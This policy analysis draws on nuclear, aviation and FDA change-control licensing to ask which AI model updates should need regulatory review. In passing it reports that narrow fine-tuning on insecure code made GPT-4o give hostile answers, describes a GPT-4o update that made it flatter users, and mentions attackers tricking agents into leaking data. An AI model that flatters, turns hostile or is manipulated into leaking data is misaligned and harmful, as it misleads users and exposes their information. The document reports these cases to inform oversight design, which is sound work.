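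The starting point is the plant's final safety analysis report, which describes the equipment and operating procedures and analyzes what would happen in various accidents. The company must keep it up to date. The license also contains technical specifications, which are firm limits such as how much backup equipment must be working while the reactor runs.

eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* (2026), the government's online text of the rule as of July 9, leaves the first decision to the company. If another regulation has more specific criteria for a change, the company follows that regulation instead. If the change requires new technical specifications, the company has to apply for a license amendment.

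For other changes, the company checks whether they affect a design function, meaning a job that the safety report relies on a piece of equipment to do. It also checks whether they affect how staff perform or control that function, or any analysis showing that the equipment will work. Repainting an office affects none of these, so the company can go ahead. Replacing an emergency pump with a different type probably affects at least one of them.

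The company's engineers then compare the change with eight criteria. The company must get an amendment before going ahead if the change would do any of the following:

1. make an accident in the safety report more than minimally more frequent
2. make a malfunction of important safety equipment more than minimally more likely
3. make the consequences of an accident in the report more than minimally worse
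4. make the consequences of a safety equipment malfunction more than minimally worse
5. create the possibility of a type of accident that the report doesn't cover
6. create the possibility of an equipment malfunction with a result that the report doesn't cover
7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material, such as the metal tubes around the fuel
8. depart from a method of analysis that the company used to show that the plant was safe

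The NRC adopted this test in 1999. Previously, companies needed approval for any change that involved an "unreviewed safety question" (Federal Register, 1999). Read literally, this phrase covered any possible increase in the probability or consequences of an accident, however small, and companies applied it inconsistently.

"Minimal" is still vague, but industry guidance that the NRC has endorsed gives a figure for radiation doses. A change can add up to 10 percent of the gap between the dose the company currently calculates for an accident and the regulatory limit. The company compares each change with the plant as already modified, so small increases can accumulate, but the amount allowed shrinks after each one. If the limit is 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose) and the calculated dose is 15, one change can add 1 rem and the next only 0.9.

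If a change meets none of the criteria, the company can make it without asking the NRC first. The company must record why the change didn't need an amendment, and at least every 24 months it must send the NRC a brief description of its changes and a summary of each evaluation. It must keep records of changes to the plant until the license ends, and records of procedure changes, tests and experiments for five years. Inspectors can use these records to challenge the company's judgment, though often only after it has made the change.

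### A new computer and a new method

A commenter on draft NRC guidance suggested an example of a change that should pass. A utility wants to move its accident calculations from a mainframe to a workstation, using the same method. The calculations are part of the safety analysis, so the utility has to evaluate the move. But the plant stays the same. Accidents and malfunctions become no more likely or severe, no new ones become possible, and the limits on the barriers don't change.

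That leaves the eighth criterion. The utility runs its cases on both computers, and the results always differ by less than 1 percent, which is within the margin of error for this kind of calculation. The rule lets a company change part of a method if the results are "essentially the same," so the utility can record the comparison and switch computers.

Suppose the utility wants to use a newer method that models the flow of cooling water more realistically, but the NRC hasn't approved it for that purpose. The plant is again unchanged, and the new calculations may be more accurate, but the utility still needs an amendment because the eighth criterion covers a switch to an unapproved method whatever the results. Without this restriction, a utility could use a more optimistic method to make its safety margins look bigger than the ones the NRC had relied on.

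The rule depends on companies evaluating their own changes well, and they don't always. Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant after deciding under section 50.59 that most of the change didn't need approval. In January 2012, a tube in one of the new generators leaked, and inspectors found unexpected wear in thousands of other tubes. The company permanently closed the plant the next year. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency had missed chances to spot weaknesses in the company's evaluation. A full review might also have missed the problem, because the wear came partly from errors in the manufacturer's computer modeling.

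### Rules under revision

Parts of section 50.59 may soon change. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations completely within 18 months. By March 2026, the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* listed 28 rulemakings. In September the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the work would continue well into 2027, as Murphy (2026) reported in *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*. The deadline passed in November with much of the work unfinished.

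The first major change to the reactor rules became final in October. It lets applicants for new reactors use test data from government demonstration projects, according to *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026). The July proposal to change section 50.59 does not appear to be final yet.

That proposal, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, could let the utility in the second example go ahead. The NRC acknowledges that the current rule can discourage companies from adopting better methods. Under the proposal, if the NRC had approved a company's program for checking methods, the company could switch methods without asking first. The program would have to test whether the calculations were accurate and estimate how far off they might be.

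The NRC would then focus more on how a company checks its simulations and less on each new simulation. This resembles moving from model approval toward a developer license. But the NRC thinks no single checking program would suit every kind of simulation, so it would have to approve the program separately for each method it covered.

A second proposed change would let companies use numerical risk estimates for the first two criteria. A company could show, for example, that replacing a pump would barely raise the estimated yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. The company would still have to preserve the plant's safety margins and layers of backup protection.

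### Britain's site license

Britain also licenses a company to operate at a particular site. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, only a corporate body can hold the license. The holder can't transfer it, so a new operator has to apply for its own. *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), still treats the Act as the basis for licensing. Under ONR guidance, the license must go to the site's primary user and clearly define the site. ONR also assesses whether the company's organization can manage the site safely.

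ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) lists the 36 standard conditions that come with the license. They cover matters from emergency shutdowns to radioactive waste. Many require the company to make and follow "adequate arrangements", so the company writes the detailed procedures itself. For many conditions, ONR can choose to approve those procedures, and the company then can't change them without ONR's permission.

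Condition 22 covers modifications to existing plant. The company sorts its modifications by importance to safety, using its own procedure rather than eight national criteria. The ONR can make the company wait for consent before starting the work or moving to the next stage. *Nuclear Site Licence Conditions*, from a license issued in 2009, counts repairs and any alteration to a safety case as modifications.

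American companies can usually tell from the eight criteria whether they need permission. In Britain, more depends on the company's own procedure and the ONR's judgment, which makes the system more flexible but less predictable. Britain is reconsidering its approach too. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* cites a July 2026 invitation from the ONR to help shape new regulatory principles.

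Condition 36 goes beyond equipment and procedures to the organization itself. The company must keep enough money and qualified staff to run the site safely, and must justify changes to its structure or resources that could affect safety. According to its guidance, the ONR can order a company to halt such a change, and the company then can't resume it without the ONR's consent. A company that wanted to lay off half its maintenance engineers would have to explain beforehand how the site would stay safe. An AI regulator with this power could intervene before a developer disbanded a safety team.

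### Why these licenses suit nuclear power

The United States has about 95 commercial reactors at fewer than 60 sites, few enough for the NRC to station its own inspectors at the plants, as it has since the late 1970s. These resident inspectors can watch operators at work, read maintenance records and question a company's evaluation of a change. There are even fewer frontier AI developers, so a government could also put inspectors in their offices, though not in every business that uses their models.

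The nuclear industry may soon find out how well its licenses work for many more reactors, because some companies want to build microreactors in factories and ship them to customers. The NRC proposed a new licensing route for them in May 2026. It had considered using its rules for research reactors, but it had not designed those rules for large numbers of microreactors, according to the Federal Register (2026) notice.

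The NRC also wants to do more of the review at the factory. Its July proposal would raise the maximum term of a manufacturing license from 15 years to 40, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). Manufacturers could also ask the NRC to approve standard operating programs that their customers could use. When many reactors are identical, it makes sense to review the shared parts once. Chinese regulators similarly require less from an app that uses an already approved AI model.

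But the same proposal would give companies more freedom to change reactors built to a certified design. The more an owner changes its reactor, the less a regulator can rely on the original review.

Reactors also change slowly compared with AI models. Murphy notes that the NRC has typically taken several years to approve new facilities and now hopes to take 18 months. Even at that speed, many AI models would be out of date before they were approved. Speeding up approval has raised doubts about the NRC's independence. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, objects that Trump's orders require the NRC to send changes to its regulations to the White House for approval. Nieh denies that the NRC is less independent and says the agency will take longer than 18 months when safety requires it.

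Engineers have spent decades studying how pipes break and pumps fail, so a nuclear company can compare each change with a detailed safety report. AI developers have no equally reliable list of possible accidents and no agreed estimates of how often they might happen. It would therefore be hard to tell whether an update had caused "more than a minimal increase" in risk or made a new type of accident possible.

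Nuclear fuel is also easier to control than model weights. When a reactor shuts down permanently, the company still needs a license to keep the used fuel, and section 50.59 continues to apply. An AI developer that lost its license would still have its weights, so the regulator would need rules for storing or deleting them. Nuclear inspectors can detect a missing fuel assembly by counting, but a similar check would not reveal stolen weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place.

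## What aviation regulators license

A US nuclear license covers a reactor, its site and the company that runs it. In aviation, the FAA separately approves an airliner's design, the factory that builds it, the individual aircraft, the airline and the pilots, all before the aircraft carries its first passengers. Accident investigators can therefore identify which of these approvals failed.

### Five permissions for one airliner

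In October 2023 Boeing delivered a new 737-9, part of the 737 MAX family, to Alaska Airlines. The first approval the aircraft needed was a type certificate, which covers a design. To get one, a manufacturer must use calculations, ground tests and flight tests to show that the design meets the FAA's airworthiness standards. An airliner must be designed so that no single system failure is catastrophic, and under FAA guidance each kind of catastrophic failure should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

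Boeing got the 737's type certificate in 1967, and the FAA has amended it for each major version since. In general, a manufacturer that changes a certified design must meet current standards for the parts it changes, but many unchanged parts can stay under older standards.

The second permission, a production certificate, lets a company build copies of an approved design. The company needs a quality system that covers, for example, its suppliers, its documents and parts that don't match the design. The certificate comes with a production limitation record, which lists the designs the company may build. When the FAA approved the 737 MAX-7 in August 2026, it issued an amended type certificate for the design and an updated record that let Boeing start production (FAA, 2026).

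Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate. To get one, the aircraft must match the approved design and be in condition for safe flight. The certificate remains valid only if the owner keeps up the required maintenance.

The airline needs an air carrier certificate. To get one, it has to show that it has qualified managers, suitable aircraft, manuals, and programs for maintenance and training, and it usually makes test flights without paying passengers. The FAA also issues the airline a list of the aircraft types it may use and the kinds of flights it may make.

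Finally, both pilots need an airline transport pilot certificate, which normally takes 1,500 hours of flying, a written exam and a practical test. Each also needs a medical certificate and a qualification for that type of aircraft.

The FAA can suspend or revoke any of these certificates when safety requires it. The holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that also investigates accidents. An appeal puts an ordinary order on hold, but an emergency order takes effect immediately.

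Suspending a pilot's certificate affects one person, suspending an air carrier certificate stops one airline, and suspending a type certificate can ground all aircraft of one design. In May 1979, an American Airlines DC-10 lost an engine on takeoff and crashed in Chicago. The FAA suspended the DC-10's type certificate in June, which grounded every U.S.-registered DC-10 for about five weeks. Investigators later traced the crash mainly to damage that the airline's mechanics had caused while removing the engine for maintenance.

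A type certificate is the closest of the five to model approval and best fits Amodei's comparison of AI models with airplanes. A production certificate is more like a developer license, because the FAA judges the company's standing procedures. An air carrier certificate licenses the company and limits what the company may do, much like a deployment permit. Airworthiness certificates have no obvious AI equivalent, since copies of a model are identical.

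### Approving the people who design

In Europe, a company that wants a type certificate for an airliner must also have a design organization approval from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Airbus, for example, has to show that it has qualified engineers with clear responsibilities, that someone independent checks each claim that a design meets the rules, and that the company monitors whether its staff follow its procedures.

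In return, the company can decide whether a design change is major or minor and approve the minor ones itself. EASA still decides whether to certify a new airliner and reviews most major changes. It can also limit, suspend or revoke the company's approval. The European system therefore combines something like a developer license with something like model approval, and the company's license determines which changes need the regulator's permission.

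American law also lets the FAA issue "design organization certificates", which are among the permissions quoted in the FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024). But the FAA has relied on delegation instead. Under its Organization Designation Authorization program, a manufacturer's own employees can do certification work for the agency, such as checking that a test result meets a standard or issuing an airworthiness certificate. Walsh (2026), in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*, explains that these employees act with the FAA's authority and that Boeing's unit operates separately within the company.

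A European design engineer works for the company, which can lose its approval if the work is bad. An American engineer with delegated authority acts for the regulator but gets a salary from the company. This lets the FAA use people who know the aircraft well and frees its own inspectors to concentrate on bigger risks, but the company may press these employees to approve its work.

### The 737 MAX crashes

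In October 2018 and March 2019, two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX jets crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On both flights that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, so MCAS repeatedly pushed it down until the pilots lost control.

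Boeing originally designed the MCAS software for unusual high-speed maneuvers. In 2016 it extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew about this change. But key FAA certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed said they did not.

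An international panel of regulators concluded in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work was adequate. The panel also heard of undue pressure on Boeing employees doing delegated work. A 2020 report by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic majority described a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the delegated employees who responded said they had perceived such pressure.

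Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and correct an MCAS malfunction. The NTSB found in September 2019 that the company had not tested how pilots would react to all the alarms a failed sensor could set off. Boeing had also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In January 2021 the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the system and agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, mostly to airlines.

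The main failure was therefore in the amended type certificate, but there were others. A Florida repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor on the Indonesian aircraft, and the FAA later revoked the shop's certificate. The crew that flew the aircraft the day before the crash had the same problem and recovered, but left important symptoms out of the maintenance log, so mechanics and the next crew didn't know how serious it had been.

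The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compared two sensors and could not keep pushing the nose down. The FAA also reviewed airlines' training programs and took over from Boeing the job of inspecting and certifying each new MAX. Doing this earlier would not have prevented the crashes, because the fault was in the approved design, and an inspector checks whether an aircraft matches that design.

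Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act tightened control over delegated employees and set penalties for managers who interfered with their work. The FAA has since done more of the difficult reviews itself. For the MAX-7, it performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and how pilots respond to warnings. The whole MAX-7 review took almost a decade.

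### The safety management rule

The 2020 act also required the FAA to mandate safety management systems at manufacturers that hold both a type certificate and a production certificate. The requirements are in Part 5 of the federal aviation regulations (14 CFR Part 5), which the FAA first issued for airlines in 2015.

A safety management system under Part 5 has four components. The safety policy sets out who is responsible, including one executive who cannot pass that responsibility to a contractor. Risk management means looking for hazards, judging how likely and serious they are, and controlling them. Safety assurance means checking whether the controls work. Safety promotion covers training and communication, so that employees know about the hazards and what to do about them.

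The FAA gives the example of an assembly worker who unknowingly uses a badly calibrated tool. Months later, pilots report small, repeated problems with the aircraft's controls to their airline. No single report would have looked alarming, but the airline passes them on to the manufacturer, which traces the problem to the tool, fixes its calibration process and finds the other aircraft that need repairs.

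In April 2024 the FAA extended Part 5 to charter and commuter airlines, air tour operators and about 65 manufacturers of aircraft, engines and propellers. Existing manufacturers have until May 28, 2027, to put their safety management systems in place. A very small operator can use a notebook instead of specialized software.

Companies must let employees report hazards confidentially and without fear of reprisal. They must also adopt a code of ethics stating that safety is their highest priority. The National Business Aviation Association objected that a company's highest priority is to stay in business by maximizing profit while controlling risk appropriately. The FAA kept the requirement because the act required it for manufacturers, and applied it to the other companies too.

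### Four missing bolts

On January 5, 2024, the 737-9 that Boeing had delivered to Alaska Airlines was flying at about 14,800 feet when a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew out. Seven passengers and a flight attendant suffered minor injuries, and the crew landed safely.

The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) traces the accident to Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. Workers there had removed four bolts to open the plug so that others could repair nearby rivets, and nobody put the bolts back. Boeing's procedure required a record of the removal, which would have led to instructions for replacing the bolts and an inspection afterward, but nobody created the record.

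The approved design included the bolts, and inspectors found them in place on the other 737-9s they checked. A review of the type certificate would therefore have missed the problem. Since 2019, the FAA had issued airworthiness certificates for the MAX itself instead of letting Boeing do so. It certified this aircraft with the bolts missing, when the cabin wall already hid the place where they belonged.

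The production certificate should have protected passengers by requiring Boeing to have a reliable quality system, which the FAA was supposed to check. Boeing's instructions for removing parts were more than 50 pages long and listed more exceptions than cases where the procedure applied. The company had substantially revised them 11 times in ten years. Between 2018 and 2023, the instructions came up in 16 regulatory compliance issues, nine that Boeing disclosed and seven that the FAA found. The FAA accepted Boeing's proposed fixes, but they didn't solve the problem.

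In the year to September 2023, FAA inspectors completed 76 audits at Renton and recorded 68 possible violations, but none specifically mentioned the removal procedure. The FAA's records system made repeated problems hard to spot, and the agency normally destroyed compliance records after five years. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight, and that the FAA's ineffective audits and enforcement contributed.

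The day after the accident, the FAA grounded the affected 737-9s until airlines had inspected them. It increased its presence at Renton and began hiring more than 15 additional inspectors. Boeing and the FAA agreed on six measures of factory performance, including employee proficiency and hours of rework per airplane.

### A cap instead of a suspension

The FAA limited 737 MAX production to 38 aircraft a month instead of suspending Boeing's production certificate. Boeing built far fewer than that in 2024. The FAA raised the limit to 42 in October 2025, after inspectors reviewed the production lines (Fortune, 2025).

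*Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026) reports that the FAA approved a 737 MAX production rate of 47 a month in May 2026. It is less clear whether a formal cap still applies. AirInsight's *737 MAX* reports that the FAA lifted the fixed limit in March and began judging Boeing's performance instead, but Boeing still went through an FAA review before the May increase. Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* reports that in the fall Boeing was taking longer than expected to stabilize production at 47 because of delays in making wings. Boeing hopes to reach 52 a month in 2027, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*.

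The cap gave Boeing a strong financial reason to improve its factory, while airlines could still get new aircraft. The FAA could also raise the cap in steps as the evidence improved. An AI regulator could similarly limit the size of a developer's new training runs and raise the limit as the company improved.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines against Boeing. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressured a delegated employee to approve a 737 MAX that the delegated employee thought did not meet the standards. Later that month the FAA returned some delegated authority to Boeing, letting it resume issuing some airworthiness certificates, alternating weeks with the agency.

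On July 20, 2026, Boeing regained this authority for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA (2026) explained that quality findings over eight months had been comparable whether Boeing or the agency issued the certificates. This is reasonable evidence that Boeing's staff were no more lenient than the FAA's. It does not show how many defects both missed, and FAA inspectors had already missed the bolts.

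### Do safety management systems reduce accidents?

Boeing had a voluntary safety management system when it built the Alaska aircraft. It had developed the system under a 2015 settlement with the FAA, and the system began operating in June 2021. The FAA accepted the system because it had the necessary processes and procedures, but did not inspect how well it worked. Most of the FAA inspectors whom investigators interviewed had not yet received training on these systems.

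Boeing's safety staff were already studying the removal procedure and the related training while the company was building the aircraft, but they did not finish in time to change either one. The NTSB called Boeing's safety management system immature and found that it had not identified the risk that led to the accident. Investigators interviewed 15 people from the 737 production line, including managers and supplier staff, and none could explain what a safety management system was.

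A safety management system is best at catching problems that generate a series of reports, such as the badly calibrated tool. Boeing had such reports about its removal procedure but responded too slowly. The missing bolts generated no reports because nobody had recorded the work. A company can also overlook a hazard when its engineers share a mistaken assumption, as Boeing's did about how pilots would respond to MCAS. The MAX crashes happened before Boeing's system began operating, so they are not a direct test of it.

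The evidence that these systems reduce accidents is encouraging but thin. *A systematic review of the effectiveness of safety management systems* (Thomas, 2012), written for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, found only 37 relevant studies among 2,009 articles. Just 14 concerned systems meant to prevent rare catastrophes, while the rest dealt with workplace health and safety. Nineteen studies used objective measures such as accidents or employee behavior, and several found significantly lower accident rates at organizations with certified systems. But companies that were already careful may be more likely to get certified. Findings also differed on which parts of a system matter most.

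The FAA acknowledged in 2024 that it lacked studies showing lower accident rates. It estimated that the extended rule would cost $47.4 million a year but did not quantify the benefits. Its analysts identified 11 accidents that better safety management by designers and manufacturers might have prevented, but they could not estimate how likely that was. Companies in the agency's voluntary program reported encouraging results, and one said that managers now responded to new high-risk problems within hours.

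Good evidence on safety management systems is hard to get, partly because serious airline accidents are rare. An airline can have a weak system for years without a crash, and a crash can still happen at an airline with a good one. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau is now studying how these systems fail in practice. Its *Safety study into the limitations in the application of safety management systems* explains that several recent investigations found significant problems with how airlines had set up and used them.

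A developer license for AI could still require a safety management system, but the regulator should test whether the system works. Inspectors could pick a known problem, such as a safeguard that users keep getting around, and find out who reported it, how long the company took to respond and whether the fix worked.

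## Which license can keep up with frequent updates

The FAA spent almost a decade reviewing the 737 MAX-7, a design that airlines may fly for 30 years, whereas an AI developer may change its main product several times in a month. A licensing law has to specify which of those changes need new permission. A license granted in January may cover a very different system by December if too few changes need permission, but if too many do, users will wait weeks for fixes while the regulator works through the backlog.

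### What changes, and how often

What an AI system can do depends on its weights, safeguards and tools, and on how much computing time it spends on each answer. A developer can change any of these separately.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a public list of changes to the models in ChatGPT, lists updates on February 10, March 16 and May 28, 2026, that each changed a model but kept its name. These updates mostly concerned style. The one in March, for instance, cut down on teasers such as "You'll never believe…" On January 22, OpenAI rewrote the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, a change that requires no training.

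In January, OpenAI also shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on typical questions, because users preferred faster answers. It accidentally shortened the thinking time of the "Extended" setting for hard questions too, and took 25 days to restore it.

A model's name is a poor guide to any of this, because a developer can release old weights under a new name or change a model's behavior without renaming it. In June 2025 OpenAI launched o3-pro, which used the same underlying model as o3 with longer reasoning, and referred readers to o3's safety documents. Public notes can also be incomplete. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists a June 24, 2026 update to "chat-latest", the version of its ChatGPT model that it offers to software developers, but its notes for ChatGPT have no entry for that month.

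Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, which cover its service for software developers, give a better idea of the pace. Between January 5 and November 9, 2026, Anthropic posted entries on 93 days, about two days a week, and launched models on 13 of them. Many other entries concern billing or account management, but some would interest a safety regulator. In August Anthropic added a tool that lets Claude operate a web browser. In September it let customers leave it to Anthropic's server to decide whether to allow an agent's action, instead of approving each action themselves. In October it let an agent write a program that runs many other agents and combines their results.

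Combining models can have a similar effect. A tool that Anthropic launched in April lets a fast model call a stronger one for guidance mid-task. Anthropic says the pair comes close to the stronger model's quality on long tasks. A regulator that had approved the fast model alone would have underestimated what customers could do with it.

Other changes made the service safer. Since October 7, a web tool for Anthropic's hosted agents has opened only addresses that already appeared in the session, for example in a user's message or a search result. This makes it harder for an attacker to trick an agent into sending private data to a website. A licensing rule that delayed every change equally would have delayed this protection.

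### Tests for a new or modified model

California requires a developer to publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The law doesn't define that phrase, so two developers could make similar updates and reach different conclusions about whether to report them. National Law Review notes that the state's technology department must review the law's definitions every year, but those definitions determine which developers and models the law covers, not what counts as a substantial modification. The vague wording does little harm in a disclosure law, which doesn't make developers wait for approval, but it would matter much more if it determined whether a company needed a license.

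Under European Union guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the legal duties of its provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to the law firm Freshfields, regulators assume such a change when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, for example, the modification would have to take more than 10^25. A modifier that can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of the EU's own threshold instead. The European Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances, according to its *General FAQ*.

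This test is easy to apply, but it doesn't cover the original developer's own updates. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), anything the original developer does to a model after the large pre-training run is part of the same model's life and never creates a new model. The developer's duties continue through these updates, but a licensing agency would need another test to decide when an update required a fresh review.

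One third would be a poor choice for that purpose anyway. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite estimates from 2025 that post-training took 10 to 20 percent of a model's total training compute, yet OpenAI's o1 owed its large gains in math and coding to post-training. Much smaller amounts of training can change how a model behaves. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. When asked a set of questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time.

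A test based on training compute also ignores how long a model reasons, which a developer can increase without more training after the model is approved. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws based on training compute would fit the technology less well as companies got more out of longer reasoning.

Europe's voluntary Code of Practice has a more useful test for the original developer. A company that signs must update its report on a model when it has reason to think its argument for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. The code's examples of what could prompt an update include further post-training, access to new tools and more computing time per answer. If the company deliberately makes such a change, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model. Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models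 at least every six months.

Anthropic also proposes a test based on danger. A developer would need to publish a new system card when it released a model that was materially more capable in one of four areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, than any it had deployed. It would also need one when a model had materially weaker safeguards than the developer had used for a comparable or stronger model. Removing an important filter could therefore require a new card even if the weights stayed the same, while a change of tone would not.

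As written, the Anthropic test applies only when a developer offers a model for general access, so a powerful model for invited partners would not need a card. A series of small updates could also add up to a large improvement without requiring one. If "materially" meant 10 percent better than the version before, four updates of 3 percent each would improve a model by almost 13 percent, but none would meet the test. The six-monthly risk reports in Anthropic's framework would probably reveal the total improvement, because they must cover material changes since the previous report. A licensing agency could detect it sooner by comparing each update with the last version it had reviewed.

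### Reporting on the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather avoid defining what counts as a new model. Developers build models by modifying and combining existing ones, so a strict definition would require paperwork for trivial adjustments, while a looser one could easily miss important changes.

They suggest that a large developer report at regular intervals on whether it has found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it is training, storing or deploying, and on how it looked for them. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm. This would apply whether the company thought of the decision as releasing a new model, changing an old one or connecting a model to a new system.

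The same approach could work for documents that describe how a model is supposed to behave. The law could require that an up-to-date document cover every model the company offers to the public. The company could write one document for all its models or a separate one for each.

This is an improvement because a company could no longer avoid a report by keeping an old name. But someone still has to decide which decisions are major, and Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that detecting new capabilities and measuring their risks would still be hard. In practice, the developer would usually decide first. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant in February, Altman described the update as "Not a huge change, but hopefully you find it a little better" (The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026)). That was probably a fair description of a change to the model's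 style. But OpenAI's tests had looked good before the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users.

### One developer's year

A rough calculation shows how much the review workload depends on this choice. Suppose a developer releases 4 new models in a year, changes their weights through post-training 12 times, and changes safeguards or tools 100 times. Suppose also that each review takes 30 days and a review team handles one change at a time.

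| What needs approval | Reviews a year | Review days | What the developer can change alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every change | 116 | 3,480 | Nothing |
| Every new model and weight update | 16 | 480 | Safeguards and tools |
| New models only | 4 | 120 | Safeguards, tools and the weights of approved models |

A single team that had to approve all 16 sets of weights would fall 115 days further behind every year. The government could hire more people, but for five such developers it would need seven teams to review every set of weights, compared with two to review only new models. If each review took 60 days, as in the Center for AI Policy's bill, it would need roughly twice as many teams in either case.

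But more staff would not shorten the wait for any one update. A developer that updated its weights every month would get approval for one update about when it finished the next. Users can wait 30 days for a better writing style, but they may need a safety fix immediately. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had flagged more of its output. A sensible rule would let a developer return to an approved version at once. Nuclear operators may similarly depart from their license in an emergency when public safety requires it.

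The agency could also use automated tests for routine updates. If testing took three days per set of weights, reviewing all 16 sets would take only 48 days. This would work well for known dangers that are easy to measure, but it would not have stopped the GPT-4o update.

Approving only new models is manageable, but it misses major changes made after approval. A developer could post-train an approved model to be much better at hacking, give it a browser and let it run for hours without supervision. The four real models in this example would each be approved once, but most of the year's changes would go unexamined.

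Under a developer license, the company could make all 116 changes without prior approval, but would have to notify the agency of major ones. Suppose it gave notice of the 4 new models, 2 of the updates and 4 changes to safeguards or tools. If officials spent 3 days on each notice, 30 days on a full review of each of 2 changes, and 30 days inspecting the company's records, the total would again be 120 days. The agency could spend that time on whichever changes looked most dangerous. But it might discover a problem only after release, so the law could make the developer wait perhaps 10 days after each notice to give officials a chance to object.

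A deployment permit could be the slowest option. Suppose the developer held separate permits to serve the general public, security researchers and hospitals. If each permit named an exact set of weights and the developer used all 16 sets of weights in every service, it would need 48 reviews, or 1,440 review days, not counting any review of safeguards or tools.

Permits would work better if they set limits instead. A permit might require the filters to block a certain share of dangerous requests in a test, and forbid the model to send money without a person's confirmation. The developer could then replace a filter whenever the new one passed the test. It would need an amendment only for changes outside those limits, such as giving the public a browser tool that the permit didn't mention.

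A hospital's permit could also require the developer to keep one version in service. Software developers can already choose fixed versions of many models, but these don't last long. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.1 on August 5, 2025, and retired it exactly a year later, with two months' notice. A yearly review of the replacement would be manageable, and the developer could still improve the filters in the meantime. A fixed version suits hospitals because they value predictability, but most users of a general chatbot would rather have the latest model.

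A developer license is therefore best suited to frequent updates, provided the agency can tell which ones to examine. Requiring approval only for new models keeps the workload down, but later changes still need some control.

### Two attempts with medical software

The FDA has tried to solve a similar problem with medical devices. It designed its reviews mainly for hardware, but a company may want to update software every few weeks. In 2017 it started a pilot program called Software Precertification, or Pre-Cert, and chose nine participants, including Apple, Samsung, Roche and several smaller firms.

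Pre-Cert was close to a developer license. The FDA planned to assess whether a company had a strong record and good procedures for patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility and cybersecurity, and whether it looked for problems before they caused harm. A company that did well could release some lower-risk software without prior review and get a faster review for riskier products. The FDA would monitor how the software performed in use.

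Senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith asked in 2018 whether the FDA had the legal authority to do this, and how it would measure a company's excellence. The agency had to run the pilot under its existing rules, which left it few suitable products to test the idea on. When it ended the pilot in September 2022, it concluded that such a system would need new legislation.

The pilot therefore provides little evidence about whether good companies reliably make safe software, but it suggests that an agency can't simply turn product approval into company licensing. Congress would have to authorize a developer license, and the agency would need evidence that its assessments of companies predicted how safe their products were.

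In December 2022 Congress explicitly allowed the FDA to approve predetermined change control plans for medical devices. Two years later the FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI software. In the plan, the company lists the changes it expects to make and explains how it will collect data, retrain the software and test the result. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The company can then make the listed changes without another application, as long as it follows the plan.

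Suppose a hospital uses software that warns nurses when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The plan might let the company retrain the software on new patient data to reduce false alarms, but release the new version only if it still detected at least 95 percent of real emergencies. If engineers found that the software could also predict emergencies an hour ahead, the company would need new permission to market it for that purpose, because the plan covered only detection.

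A developer could submit a similar plan with each new frontier model. The plan might allow monthly post-training to improve writing and programming, as long as the model's scores on tests of hacking and biology stayed below agreed limits and its filters worked at least as well as before. If 10 of the 12 updates in the example stayed within the plans, the agency would review 4 new models and 2 updates, which would take 180 days instead of 480.

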